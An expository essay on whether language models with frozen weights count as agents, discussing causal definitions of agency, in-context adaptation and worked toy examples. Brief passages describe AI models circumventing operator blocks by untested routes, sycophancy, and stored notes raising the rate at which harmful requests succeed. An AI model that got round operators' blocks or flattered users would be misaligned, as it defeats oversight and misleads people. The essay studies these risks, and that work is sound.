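# Can a Language Model with Frozen Weights Be an Agent? In-Context Adaptation and Causal Tests of Agency

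## Frozen weights, context and causal experiments

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and developers usually don't change them while the model is in use. The model's behaviour still varies a great deal, because it also depends on the text the model is given. Whether such a system can count as an agent depends partly on what it means to adapt. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, roughly their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

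Suppose a chatbot controls the heating in an office through a tool with two commands, "up" and "down". A user asks for 20 degrees. The room is at 18, so the chatbot sends "up", but an electrician has crossed two wires and the thermometer then reads 17. The chatbot sends "up" again and gets 16. It then switches to "down", gets 17, and keeps sending "down" until the room reaches 20. If the user had instead typed that the commands now worked in reverse, the chatbot would have sent "down" from the start. The weights stay the same in both cases. Two observers can agree on all of these events and still disagree about how to describe them. One will say that the chatbot found out that its actions had new effects and adapted to them. The other will say that nothing in the chatbot changed, because a fixed function received a new input and returned a new output.

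The office is invented, but experimenters have tested similar cases. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to use tools, one by imitating correct examples and the other by being rewarded for right answers. They then changed what some tools did but kept the tools' interfaces the same. A tool that had multiplied a number by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new factor. The copy trained on rewards was better at following the new description, while the copy trained by imitation more often used the old factor. Both copies did badly when a task required two tools in the reverse of the original order, although the documentation stated the new order. *AutoEnv* (2025) inverted what agents saw on the screen. Agents adjusted through interaction in a grid world that drew floor as wall and wall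 as floor, but failed to adjust in a picture-completion task with inverted colour values.

### Weights, training and the context

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the piece that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, describes the usual sequence of development. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples or with rewards for good outputs. At deployment, developers make the finished system available for use. They may later train it further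 and release a new version, but the weights don't change between versions. A trained model is called frozen when its weights stay fixed during use.

A forward pass is one run of the model's computation from input to output. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), processes them through its layers once, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and from the second pass on, the input includes the tokens the model has already generated.

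The context is all the text a model can read when it computes its next output. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any results that tools have returned, and everything the model has written so far in the conversation. Nothing else carries over from one output to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p to an answer a. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model, which the textbook calls the harness, supplies the earlier text again with each new message. The harness also runs the tools and pastes their results into the next prompt.

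The heating case then looks like this:

- p₁ = instructions, request, "18 degrees"; the model returns "up"
- p₂ = p₁, "up", "17 degrees"; the model returns "up"
- p₃ = p₂, "up", "16 degrees"; the model returns "down"

The function is the same in all three lines. Strictly, it returns probabilities, and by the third line "down" has become the likely draw. Lv and colleagues write the general pattern as h′ = (h, a, o), where the new history h′ is the old history h plus the latest action a and observation o. If someone deleted the two disappointing readings, the next call would probably begin with "up" again.

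A harness can also keep text for much longer than one conversation. Suppose the manual for a set of file tools lists the commands "open" and "read" but doesn't mention that "read" works only on the identifier that "open" returns. A model that knows only the manual may misuse "read" in every new task. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let a model try out its tools once in a sandbox, stored the raw responses, and had the software paste at most three short excerpts into the context at each step of later tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on a benchmark of multi-step tool use rose from 41.75% to 49.75% with no change to its weights.

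### Learning from examples in the prompt

Consider a prompt of four lines:

```
b!r.e/a,d = bread
c.l/o!u,d = cloud
g/a.r!d,e.n = garden
s!t.r/e,e!t =
```

A capable model continues with "street". No line states the rule, and without the first three lines, almost anything could follow the fourth. This is an example of in-context learning, in which examples or information in the context change how a frozen model behaves on a task. In-context learning became widely known in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could perform many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

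Brown and colleagues contrasted prompting with fine-tuning, in which developers train the weights further on a dataset for one task, typically with thousands of examples. For GPT-3 they usually put between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt and changed no weights. When the task was to remove stray symbols from words, larger models gained more from each added example than small ones did. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or only recognises one that it met during training. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour in every later conversation, whereas the effect of a prompt lasts only while its text stays in the context.

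Experience can therefore affect later behaviour through the context or through the weights, and Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured what each contributes. They gave a model with 9 billion parameters 109 tasks from four environments, such as repairs to one code repository or queries to one database. When the model started every task afresh, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. When the context held records of its earlier attempts and the feedback on each, its success rate rose to 49.4% in the best arrangement. They scored each task on attempts made before any experience of that task had entered the context, so the gain came from experience of other tasks. Updating the weights as well raised the rate to 51.6%, but most of the improvement in this experiment came through the context.

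### Policies and rewards

The vocabulary for choosing and improving actions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Its simplest standard example is a slot machine with two arms. Pulling either arm is an action, and the reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *TextBandit* (2025) tests language models on this game, described in plain words. In one configuration, one arm wins 65% of the time and the other 30%, and the model is told only whether it earned a token.

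A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the left arm is the better one and a player pulls it with probability q, the average reward per pull is

0.65q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.35q,

which is highest at q = 1, always left. Now let the casino swap the arms overnight. The average becomes 0.65 − 0.35q, and the player who always pulls left drops from 0.65 to 0.30.

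A situation can include what has happened so far. For example, a player might repeat the last arm after a win and change arms after a loss. In the long run, this player pulls the better arm two thirds of the time, for an average reward of about 0.53. If the arms swap payoffs, the player soon pulls the other arm two thirds of the time, so the choices follow the payoffs even though the rule has not changed.

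An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. For the slot machine, an episode can be a single pull or a session of a hundred pulls. The choice affects how we describe the player above, whose behaviour changes from pull to pull under a rule that stays the same for the whole session.

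Language models can play the game with a record of past pulls and payouts in their context. When a frozen model's actions improve because of this record, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Models don't always improve this way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a two-armed machine whose payoffs switched at trial 50. Centaur's shift away from the arm that had stopped paying was weak and varied widely between runs, and in some runs it never switched.

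### Observing a variable and setting it

Low air pressure causes storms and also makes a barometer's needle fall. A causal graph of this has one arrow from pressure to the needle and another from pressure to the storm, but none between the needle and the storm. Causal modelling began in the statistics of the 1920s, especially in the work of the biologist Sewall Wright, according to *Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

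Anyone who sees the needle low should take a coat. Anyone who pushes the needle down with a finger has learned nothing about the weather. Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two cases are. Say that pressure is low on 30% of days, that a storm follows on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, and that the barometer never errs. Then

P(storm | needle low) = 0.80,

but when somebody pushes the needle down on a random day,

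P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

which is the chance of a storm on any day at all. The "do" marks an intervention: someone sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it loose from its usual causes and leaves every other relation in the graph as it was. Interventions can also reveal where the arrows are. To find out whether an arrow runs from A to B, Kenton and colleagues explain, an experimenter intervenes on A, holds all other variables fixed, and checks whether B responds.

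Suppose the office logs show that "down" commands tend to follow falling temperatures. The readings may have caused the commands, or the time of day may explain both, since in the evening the building cools and people going home ask for less heating. An experimenter can find out by changing one reading in the context from 19 to 16, leaving every other word the same, and running the model again. Frozen models suit this kind of experiment well because one can restart the same model from the same context a thousand times, which is impossible with a person. The electrician's mistake was also an intervention, but a larger one, because it changed how every later command affected the temperature.

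### Behaviour that changes after release

Before a model is released, safety testers observe its behavior in a limited number of contexts. In use it encounters many others, including long records of its own work. If the model only repeats learned responses, a change in its surroundings will mostly make it fail. A chatbot that kept sending "up" would leave the office colder and colder, and someone would notice. If the model instead adapts to the effects of its actions, it may keep reaching the same outcome by a route that never came up in testing. That is welcome when the outcome is a warm office, but much less so when operators blocked the usual route to try to prevent the outcome.

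The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Freezing the weights does not close this gap. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that a persistent system with a fixed model inside can still accumulate memory, meet new observations, use tools, and change the surroundings that supply its later inputs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent may pick up combinations of tools after its evaluation that lead to behaviour no evaluator saw.

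The effect can appear without any harmful material in the context. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frozen models stored notes from harmless tasks, such as ordinary web browsing, and then gave them harmful requests. On a test set for web-browsing agents, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now older models. It rose for all seven models on all three test sets. To test whether longer prompts caused the rise, Zhao and colleagues ran a related version in which they replaced the notes with padding of the same length. With GPT-4o, 51% of harmful requests succeeded with the notes and 38% with the padding, so the content of the notes was responsible. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the notes recording how to complete tasks but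 containing little about when to refuse. The results are equally compatible with a model that pursues some outcome more effectively and one that has picked up a habit of finishing whatever it starts.

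## The causal definition of an agent and its verdict on frozen policies

Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a thing best by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes from this the idea that an agent's outputs are "moved by reasons". An agent picks an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants, as when a firm sets a price to maximise its profit. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but that isn't why it is there.

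The two cases differ in what happens when the world changes, which nobody could tell just by looking at the price and the rock. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm heard about it, the firm would charge a different price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. That is why Kenton and colleagues define an agent by whether it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The condition that the firm hears about the change is important.

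### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turn "would adapt if" into a set of experiments, and their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (call the choice D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time (call its final position X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chances are

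going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

The gap between them is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the better direction flips whenever either p or q crosses one half.

| p (ice) | q (cheese) | Going right | Going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
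| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that normally goes right will go left if it knows that the cheese has moved, or that the ice now usually sends it the opposite way from the one it chooses. If it knows that both have changed, it will still go right.

D, X and U are object-level variables, meaning that each takes a value in a single episode. The numbers p and q instead describe the rules by which X depends on D and U depends on X. The mouse's policy, or way of choosing, is also a rule. Kenton and colleagues represent each rule with a mechanism variable, written with a tilde: D̃ for the mouse's policy, X̃ for the ice and Ũ for the placing of the cheese.

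Their Definition 1 states this in general. A structural causal model computes each variable from its causes plus some random noise. A mechanised one has object-level variables and mechanism variables, paired one to one. Each mechanism specifies how its paired variable depends on that variable's object-level causes. Arrows between object-level variables may not form a loop, but arrows between mechanisms may, as when two rival firms each adjust their pricing to the other's.

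The two kinds of variable allow two kinds of intervention. Picking the mouse up once and setting it down on the left changes only X, and the mouse can't adapt because it had already settled how to choose. If someone permanently covers the ice with sand, that changes X̃, and a mouse that encounters the sanded floor repeatedly can adapt to it.

Most causal modelling assumes that mechanisms don't respond to each other. For example, the law that makes air colder at high altitude is the same in every country, however the mountains are arranged. An agent breaks this assumption because its rule for choosing depends on the mechanisms that determine what its choice will cause. In the mouse's world, D causes X and X causes U, but the arrow between mechanisms runs from Ũ back to D̃, and we search for agents by looking for backward arrows like this one.

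### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it responds to the ice only because of the cheese. To separate the two, an experimenter has to cut some causal connections and see which responses remain.

The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention (Definition 2). It changes the rule for a variable V so that V no longer depends on its object-level causes:

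Pr(V | causes of V, do(ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(ṽ))

Suppose a keeper starts to give the mouse cheese on the toss of a coin, wherever the mouse ends up, so U no longer depends on X. Because this is a standing rule, a mouse that knows it can adjust. It couldn't adjust if the keeper had interfered in only one episode.

Definition 3 uses these cuts to pick out terminal edges, the arrows that mark what a policy responds to for its own sake. The children of a variable are the object-level variables directly downstream of it. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if

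- Ṽ still responds to W̃ under at least one intervention that cuts W off from its children, and
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ under every intervention that cuts V off from its children.

The arrow from X̃ to D̃ represents the mouse's response to how slippery the ice is. The only child of X is U, and if the keeper sets U by tossing a coin, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice. Its response to X̃ disappears, so the arrow from X̃ to D̃ isn't terminal. The utility U has no children, so there are no links to cut and the mouse still responds to Ũ. The second test removes the effect of the mouse's choice by having someone carry it to a random square whatever it chose. The usual place of the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to prefer one direction, and its response to Ũ disappears. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ therefore passes both tests.

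The test with the carried mouse excludes systems that respond without any purpose. For example, a clockwork mouse with a magnet in its nose would turn towards cheese in a steel tin. Moving the tin changes which way the toy turns, just as moving the cheese changes which way the real mouse goes. But the toy turns towards the tin even when someone is about to carry the toy off to a random square.

### From experiments to a diagram of agents

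Algorithm 1 finds the arrows and labels them:

1. For every ordered pair of variables W and V, mechanisms included, vary W with all the others held fixed, and draw an arrow from W to V if V's distribution ever changes.
2. Check that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism. If not, stop with an error.
3. For each arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another, Ṽ, cut W off from its children and vary W̃ again. If Ṽ still responds, label the arrow terminal.
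4. Cut V off from its children and vary W̃ once more. If Ṽ responds even now, remove the label.

Algorithm 2 then needs no further experiments. For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, the algorithm marks V as a decision and W as a utility. It marks every other variable as chance, and assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. The output is a game graph, a diagram showing each agent's decisions, the information available for them and the utilities they serve. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. If none of a system's mechanisms respond to each other, its game graph contains no agents.

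The causal definition is useful when a plausible diagram is wrong. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will earn. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as acting on the critic's predictions and the critic as trying to predict accurately. Their procedure finds two agents, but only the critic's rule responds directly to how actions change the world. A researcher who drew the critic as the sole agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its own reward, when the actor and critic together influence both. Drawing the two parts as a single unit gives one agent with the expected incentive.

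Content recommendation is a harder case. Researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing those opinions. The design looks safe on the ordinary diagram, but developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, which reflect how people's opinions shifted in response to recommendations. Changing how people react to recommendations therefore changes the predictions, which in turn changes the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, on this reading, the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way.

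### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together return the correct game graph under five assumptions. In plain words:

- **Assumption 1.** Group the decisions with the utilities they lead to. Each connected group belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
- **Assumption 2.** Whatever rules the experimenters change, every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, given what the other agents do.
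- **Assumption 3.** An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a motive.
- **Assumption 4.** Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- **Assumption 5.** The experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

They single out Assumption 1 as excluding interesting cases and call the others "more benign". If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, for example, the procedure merges them into a single agent. If an agent's choice can affect its own payoff only by changing another agent's policy, the procedure misclassifies the choice as a chance variable.

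Assumption 2 is a strong one for real systems, though, because it requires an agent to find out about every change and respond optimally. People often do neither. The tool-using models that Lv and colleagues tested could follow some changes in the documentation but not others, so they violate the assumption even though they are nothing like a rock. Assumption 5 is also hard to satisfy outside software. For example, nobody can rewrite the rules of a housing market to see how a landlord reacts.

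A violation does very little harm to the search for arrows, because a single response to a single intervention is enough to draw an arrow. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which they expect the procedure to find an agent's decisions, though it may then label other things as decisions too. The outcome, or some step on the way to it, must be among the variables and must matter enough to shape behaviour. There must also be interventions that change which policy is best, and the policy must be able to respond to them.

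The final step of Algorithm 1 is much stricter, because a single response when nothing is at stake removes the terminal label. For example, a mouse might turn out of habit towards the usual place of the cheese even though someone is about to carry the cheese away. Taken literally, the algorithm would treat that mouse like the magnetic toy. Assumption 3 excludes such mice, but habits are common in animals and trained networks, so anyone who applies the test will need to allow for some habitual responses.

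Kenton and colleagues later stated the scope of their result more carefully. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describes an algorithm for discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". What counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

### Humans, thermostats and trained policies

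Humans pass the test easily. Kenton and colleagues observe that people would usually change their behaviour if someone suitably informed them that the consequences of their actions had changed, and that informing them is simple because they understand language.

A thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would keep switching the machine on as the room got colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

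Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained policies. They argue that most reinforcement learning systems would pursue a different policy only if developers retrained them in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the resulting policy "in general, won't be an agent according to our definition". Their reason is that the policy is frozen after training, so it won't adapt when its actions begin to influence the world in a new way.

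Suppose developers train a small network to choose a direction in the mouse's world while the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and then freeze it. The network goes right. If the cheese is then on the left 90% of the time, the frozen network still goes right, and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. It adapts only if the developers train it again in the changed world, where it learns to go left and gets back to 70%.

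This network's inputs contain no information about the change. It receives no record of where the cheese has been or of its own failures, and its fixed weights can't adjust to either. The inference from "frozen" to "won't adapt" is therefore sound for this network, but it need not hold for every network with fixed weights. The qualifiers "most" and "in general" suggest that Kenton and colleagues didn't intend it to, though they don't describe what an exception would look like.

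### Inherited agency

Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider how a system came about as an insight, though they admit it may seem inconvenient. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. We can call this inherited agency, which a thermostat gets from its designers and a trained policy gets from training.

When a summary of *Discovering Agents* by Kenton and colleagues appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that goes into a fight must have some representation of saving its queen. An author of the paper replied that evolution would have given humans a different reflex in a different kind of world, so the reflex comes from a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat comes from a decision by its designers. The author said the same of the ant, then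 described "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. The author counted humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but thought an ant probably isn't quite one. The author offered this as a topic for further thought and gave no formal definition.

Another reader objected that most people take agents to be physical systems, so a system combined with the process of its creation is a strange candidate. A thermostat combined with its creation process, for example, includes an engineering department and several years of history. This is odd, but the problem may be mostly one of wording. One can accept that the thermostat suits its purpose because its designers were responsive to that purpose, without believing that the engineers are parts of some larger object.

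A more serious difficulty is that too many things have inherited agency. Suppose a plumber had picked out the rock to block the pipe. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock together with its selection now passes the test, although neither the rock nor the pipe is any different. By that standard, every spoon and doorstop has inherited agency. The concept explains why a thing is good at what it does, but it doesn't predict what the thing will do once circumstances change. The rewired thermostat fails to achieve its designers' goal, whereas a proper agent in the same position would look for another way to warm the room. Nobody disputes that a trained language model has inherited agency in this sense, but it remains an open question whether the frozen model has any agency of its own.

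### A rival definition by compression

An earlier definition, also based on Dennett, gives almost the opposite verdict on frozen policies. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing any system that turns inputs into outputs. A device description gives the mapping directly: in this situation, do that. An agent description names a goal and predicts whatever actions would serve it. An observer starts with even odds and updates on the system's behaviour:

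P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability that the agent descriptions together assigned to the observed outputs, with each description weighted by its prior plausibility, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions. In the idealised version for devices, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter descriptions count for more. Kenton and colleagues summarise the idea by saying that an agent is a system whose behaviour compresses well once we assume an objective.

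Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were tables that gave the next move from the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead, with some room for error. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables without errors. The agent descriptions had the triangle heading for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The triangle counted as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It even counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. There, the agent description was more probable than the device description only after Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal, so the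 answer depends partly on which hypotheses the observer brings. They accept this and call their definition relative.

Their most relevant example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go. This network picks a move directly from the position, without searching ahead, and its weights don't change during a game. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short and predicts a lot. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive.

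Their formalism also allows a fixed function to learn. They define a policy as a map from the entire history of inputs and outputs to the next action, and they allow an agent to start with uncertain beliefs about its environment and update them. A system can therefore change its behaviour partway through a history while keeping the same policy, and its agency does not depend on whether the underlying function has changed.

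Kenton and colleagues reply with two objections. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress. The mouse's choice in one episode takes a single bit to record, and no statement of a goal is shorter than that. Second, a test based only on what a system actually does may count accidental success as agency, as with the rock in the pipe.

The objection about small choices is a good one, though a record of many choices under changing conditions would give an observer more evidence. The rock is a weaker example than it looks, because "It stays where it is" is about as short as a description can be, and Orseau and colleagues themselves treat a falling stone as something physics predicts better than any goal does. But the worry holds in a richer case. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's network would presumably keep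 taking territory and lose, while an informed human would start giving it away. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from a record of ordinary games, however long. That doesn't matter for predicting the next move in a normal game, but the causal definition is better for predicting what a system will do after its environment changes.

### Adaptation by degrees

Three of the authors of *Discovering Agents* returned to the subject a year later with two new colleagues. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Agency from a causal perspective*, still treat adaptation as the most important feature of an agent, but they no longer present it as all or nothing. Their example is a Mr Jones, who waters the lawn because watering makes the grass green. Replace the lawn with a kind of grass that needs less water, and Mr Jones may water it less. How agentic this makes Mr Jones depends on several things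 that one could measure separately:

- speed, or how soon the policy changes after the rules do;
- effectiveness, or how well the system performs with the intervention compared with how it performs without it;
- robustness, or which changes in the environment it adapts to appropriately;
- retargetability, or which changes in its utility it adapts to.

The mouse illustrates all four. After the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that goes left only 80% of the time finds it with probability 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, which is 0.08 below the best possible 0.70. This shortfall is called regret, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest worst-case regret as a measure of performance. If the mouse needed two hundred trials to get that far, it is slow. If it copes with moved cheese but not with reversed ice, it lacks robustness. If it can't learn to go after seeds when seeds are what satisfies it,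 it isn't retargetable. Algorithm 2 would produce the same diagram for a mouse that does all of this well and for one that barely manages any of it.

MacDermott and colleagues list four further dimensions of agency: the range of options a system has, its influence on the world, the coherence of its goals across decisions, and self-preservation. They mention two more that could be added, which are how separate the system is from its environment and how much of that environment it perceives. On such a scale, a human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish is more agentic than a thermostat. AlphaGo's goals are more coherent than a human's, but it has far fewer options.

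MacDermott and colleagues also use Dennett's ladder, which sorts creatures by how they adapt. From lowest to highest, Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian ones by experience, Popperian ones by planning and Gregorian ones by learning from others. A species that grows thicker fur over many generations is on the lowest rung, while a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat adapts within a minute. They write that language models probably belong on the highest rung, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from humans during pre-training.

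This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 conclusion that RL policies are generally not agents. A system whose weights are fixed in use now shares the top rung with human beings. A year after that conclusion, MacDermott and colleagues include "RL policies" among their examples of goal-directed agents. They also suggest that a sycophantic language model, one that shifts its answers to match each user's politics, may be pursuing a goal such as pleasing people.

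The shift comes partly from treating agency as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. The thermostat can score low on the graded account and fail the yes-or-no test without contradiction. The ladder also puts inherited and proper agency on a single scale, since on the Darwinian rung it is the species that adapts, not the individual animal.

But the conflict over language models is harder to resolve. They were placed so high for two reasons, pre-training and teaching in the prompt. Pre-training changes the weights, so by the 2022 reasoning it is part of the creation process and gives the model only inherited agency. Teaching in the prompt is different because it happens after the weights are fixed.

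Even then, a system can be teachable without adapting to consequences. The ladder ranks systems by where their information comes from, while the causal definition also requires that a system respond for the sake of an outcome. If someone tells a frozen model that the cheese is now usually on the left, and the model goes left, it has learned from someone else in the Gregorian way. But only the cutting experiments could show whether it went left to get the cheese or just out of a habit of going wherever the prompt mentions.

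Whether the model has adapted also depends on how we describe its policy. Kenton and colleagues say that a person who hears the news about the cheese and turns left has adapted, and they don't ask whether the person's brain was always disposed to turn left on hearing such news. If we describe the model in the same way, it has adapted too, and it is one of the exceptions that "in general" allows. If its policy is instead the complete function from prompts to actions, that function already covered both messages about the cheese and hasn't changed.

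## What counts as the policy of a model whose weights never change

Both descriptions of the model have an exact form. Let h stand for a history, meaning everything the context contains so far, and let w stand for the frozen weights. On one description, the policy is the whole function from histories to actions:

π_w(a | h) = the probability that the model takes action a after history h.

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and they see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

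For the other description, split the history in two. One part, c, is the record of earlier episodes together with any instructions. The rest, s, is what the model can see of the present episode. Hold c fixed, and what remains is the context-induced policy:

π_c(a | s) = π_w(a | c, s).

In the mouse's world the mouse sees nothing before it chooses, so π_c comes down to a single number, the probability of going right after the record c. Many models write out some reasoning before they act. That reasoning belongs to the episode, so we average over every text r that the model might write:

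π_c(a | s) = Σ_r π_w(r | c, s) · π_w(a | c, s, r).

Nothing that happens while the model is in use can change π_w, so if "policy" means π_w, a frozen model never adapts and no experiment is needed to show it. The context-induced policy π_c can change, because c grows with every episode. A record of five failures on the right may produce a different π_c from a record of five successes. The small network that kept going right after the cheese had moved receives no such record, so its past failures and successes can't change its π_c.

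### Which policy the causal definition is about

Kenton and colleagues don't distinguish π_w from π_c, but their account of how to run the experiments mostly settles the question. They imagine putting the mouse in the same three squares repeatedly and letting it adapt only on the basis of earlier episodes. A mechanism intervention applies in every episode, while an object-level intervention applies in a single episode, after the mouse has finished learning. To measure the mouse's policy, the experimenters observe many episodes after its behaviour has settled, though strictly they would need infinitely many.

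An appendix to the paper works this out for a bandit algorithm, a program that plays slot machines. In each round the program chooses an arm X and receives a reward U. Two rounds are enough to get the diagram:

1. Draw X¹, U¹, X² and U², with a mechanism for each. What happened in round 1 influences how the program chooses in round 2, so arrows run from X¹ and U¹ to X̃².
2. Remove X¹ and U¹. The route from the payout rule Ũ¹ through U¹ to X̃² becomes one direct arrow.
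3. Merge the rounds, so that X̃¹ and X̃² become X̃, and Ũ¹ and Ũ² become Ũ. Observing X̃ means observing the rule for round 2, while setting X̃ means setting it in both rounds.

This leaves a terminal arrow from Ũ to X̃, and the procedure marks the arm as a decision and the reward as a utility.

But a bandit algorithm is a fixed program, and only its store of past results changes between rounds. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless say that its policy in round 2 depends on round 1, so they must mean something like π_c. This is consistent with their verdict on frozen policies if that verdict concerns policies that see only the current episode, as many reinforcement learning policies do.

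### The mouse's game inside a context

A keeper can give a frozen model the mouse's problem by writing a small game program and pasting the result of each trial into the model's context. The parts of the two setups correspond as follows.

| In the mouse's world | With a frozen model |
|---|---|
| X̃, the ice | the software's rule for turning a choice into a position |
| Ũ, the placing of the cheese | the software's rule for placing the cheese |
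| D̃, the mouse's policy | π_c, after a record made under those rules |
| mechanism intervention | change a rule and build up a new record under it |
| object-level intervention | change the position in one trial after the record is complete |

The model can be very simple. Suppose the keeper makes a program try each side five times and record the results. On the eleventh trial, the program follows a fixed rule. It goes to the side with the higher success rate, or chooses at random if the two are equal.

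With the original odds, the right pays off 70% of the time and the left 30%. The right has the better record after ten trials with probability 0.850, and the two sides tie with probability 0.103, so

π_c(right) = 0.850 + ½ × 0.103 ≈ 0.90, averaged over possible records.

If the keeper puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and starts again with an empty record, the figure is 0.10. This almost reverses the program's π_c without changing its π_w.

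The program also passes the cutting tests. If the keeper hands out cheese on the toss of a coin, both sides are equally likely to yield cheese, and the program moves right half the time, however slippery the ice. If the keeper carries the program's piece to a random square whatever it chose, both sides are again equally likely to yield cheese, and the usual place of the cheese makes no difference. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal, and the procedure classifies the program as an agent. It is a weak agent and would score low on almost everything in the graded account of MacDermott and colleagues, but it shows that a fixed function can meet the adaptation criterion.

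### Being told and finding out

Instead of running the ten trials, the keeper could type into the context that the cheese is now usually on the left. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "pre-policy" interventions, which the players know about before they choose their policies, from "post-policy" interventions, which come too late for them to adjust. For a frozen model, a change is pre-policy if the context reflects it before the model acts.

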